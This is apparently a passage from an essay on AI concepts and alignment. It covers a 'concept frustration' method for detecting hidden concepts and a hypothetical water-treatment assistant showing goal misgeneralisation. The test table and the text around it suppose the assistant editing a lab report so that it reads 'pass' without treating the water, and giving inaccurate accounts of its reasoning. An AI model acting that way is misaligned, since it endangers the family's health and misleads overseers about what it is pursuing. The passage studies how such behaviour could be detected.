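The assistant may also act on something the woman has no concept of. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect this. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, someone who goes below the surface gets closer to both. Depth is a hidden concept that makes her two familiar ones behave inconsistently.

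The researchers give each pair of concepts a sign, which is + if the two pull the same way in the task at hand and − if they pull in opposite ways. Known concepts A and B are frustrated by a hidden concept H when

sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, H) × sign(B, H).

For the traveller, the left side is negative. Depth is negatively related to each distance, so the right side is (−) × (−) = +. Similarly, the woman may assume that clear water is generally safe, which makes the left side positive. If the assistant has learned to adjust the amount of bleach, which makes water clearer but less safe, the right side is (+) × (−) = −.

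In 50 simulations of each world, the measure was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. A simpler measure, which compared the representations but ignored the task, didn't distinguish the two worlds. So a model's concepts may seem to match a person's until we check which of them affect its decisions. The method can show that something is missing from the woman's list, but somebody still has to work out that the missing item is bleach.

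### Talking about water and acting on something else

Cappelen and Dever describe a network trained to recognise stop signs in photographs. The network may really be responding to a complicated pattern in the pixels, which they call S, that went with stop signs in the training photographs. Changes too small for a person to notice can remove S from a picture of a stop sign, and the network then fails to recognise the sign. We can call this a mistake only if the network's output is about stop signs. So the output can refer to stop signs even though S produces it.

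The same could be true of an assistant that manages the woman's water treatment. Suppose the laboratory reports were always accurate during its training. The assistant writes "I'll keep your family's water clean", and its words refer to her water and to what people count as clean. But its choice of treatment may depend only on whether the report reads "pass". This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The woman couldn't detect it by reading the message more carefully, because she has already understood it correctly.

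Researchers could try to find out which of the two guides the assistant:

| What the researchers do | If clean water guides it | If the report guides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give it a "pass" along with clear signs of lead | It investigates the lead | It stops |
| Let it edit the report without treating the water | It leaves the report alone | It may edit the report |
| Alter its internal representation of the lead level, but not of the report | Its treatment changes | Its treatment stays the same |
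| Ask what it is trying to do | "Keep the water clean" | "Keep the water clean" |

The last test is nearly useless on its own. Asking the assistant to explain its reasoning step by step may not help much either because, as Chalmers notes, models' written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of why they gave an answer.

The first test has a weakness too, since an assistant might stop because it hasn't understood the signs of lead. The researchers can check by asking it whether there is lead in the water. If it answers correctly that there is and still does nothing, ignorance doesn't explain its behaviour. We would seldom need to check with a person, because someone who can explain what lead does to children, and knows that it is in her family's water, will usually do something about it. The same may not be true of a model, since *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues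 that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

The third test is the most direct, but it works only if researchers can change one representation without disturbing the other. If the report always matched the water during training, the network may never have learned to represent them separately. The researchers would then have to train it on cases in which the report is wrong, which would also push it toward having preferences about the water.
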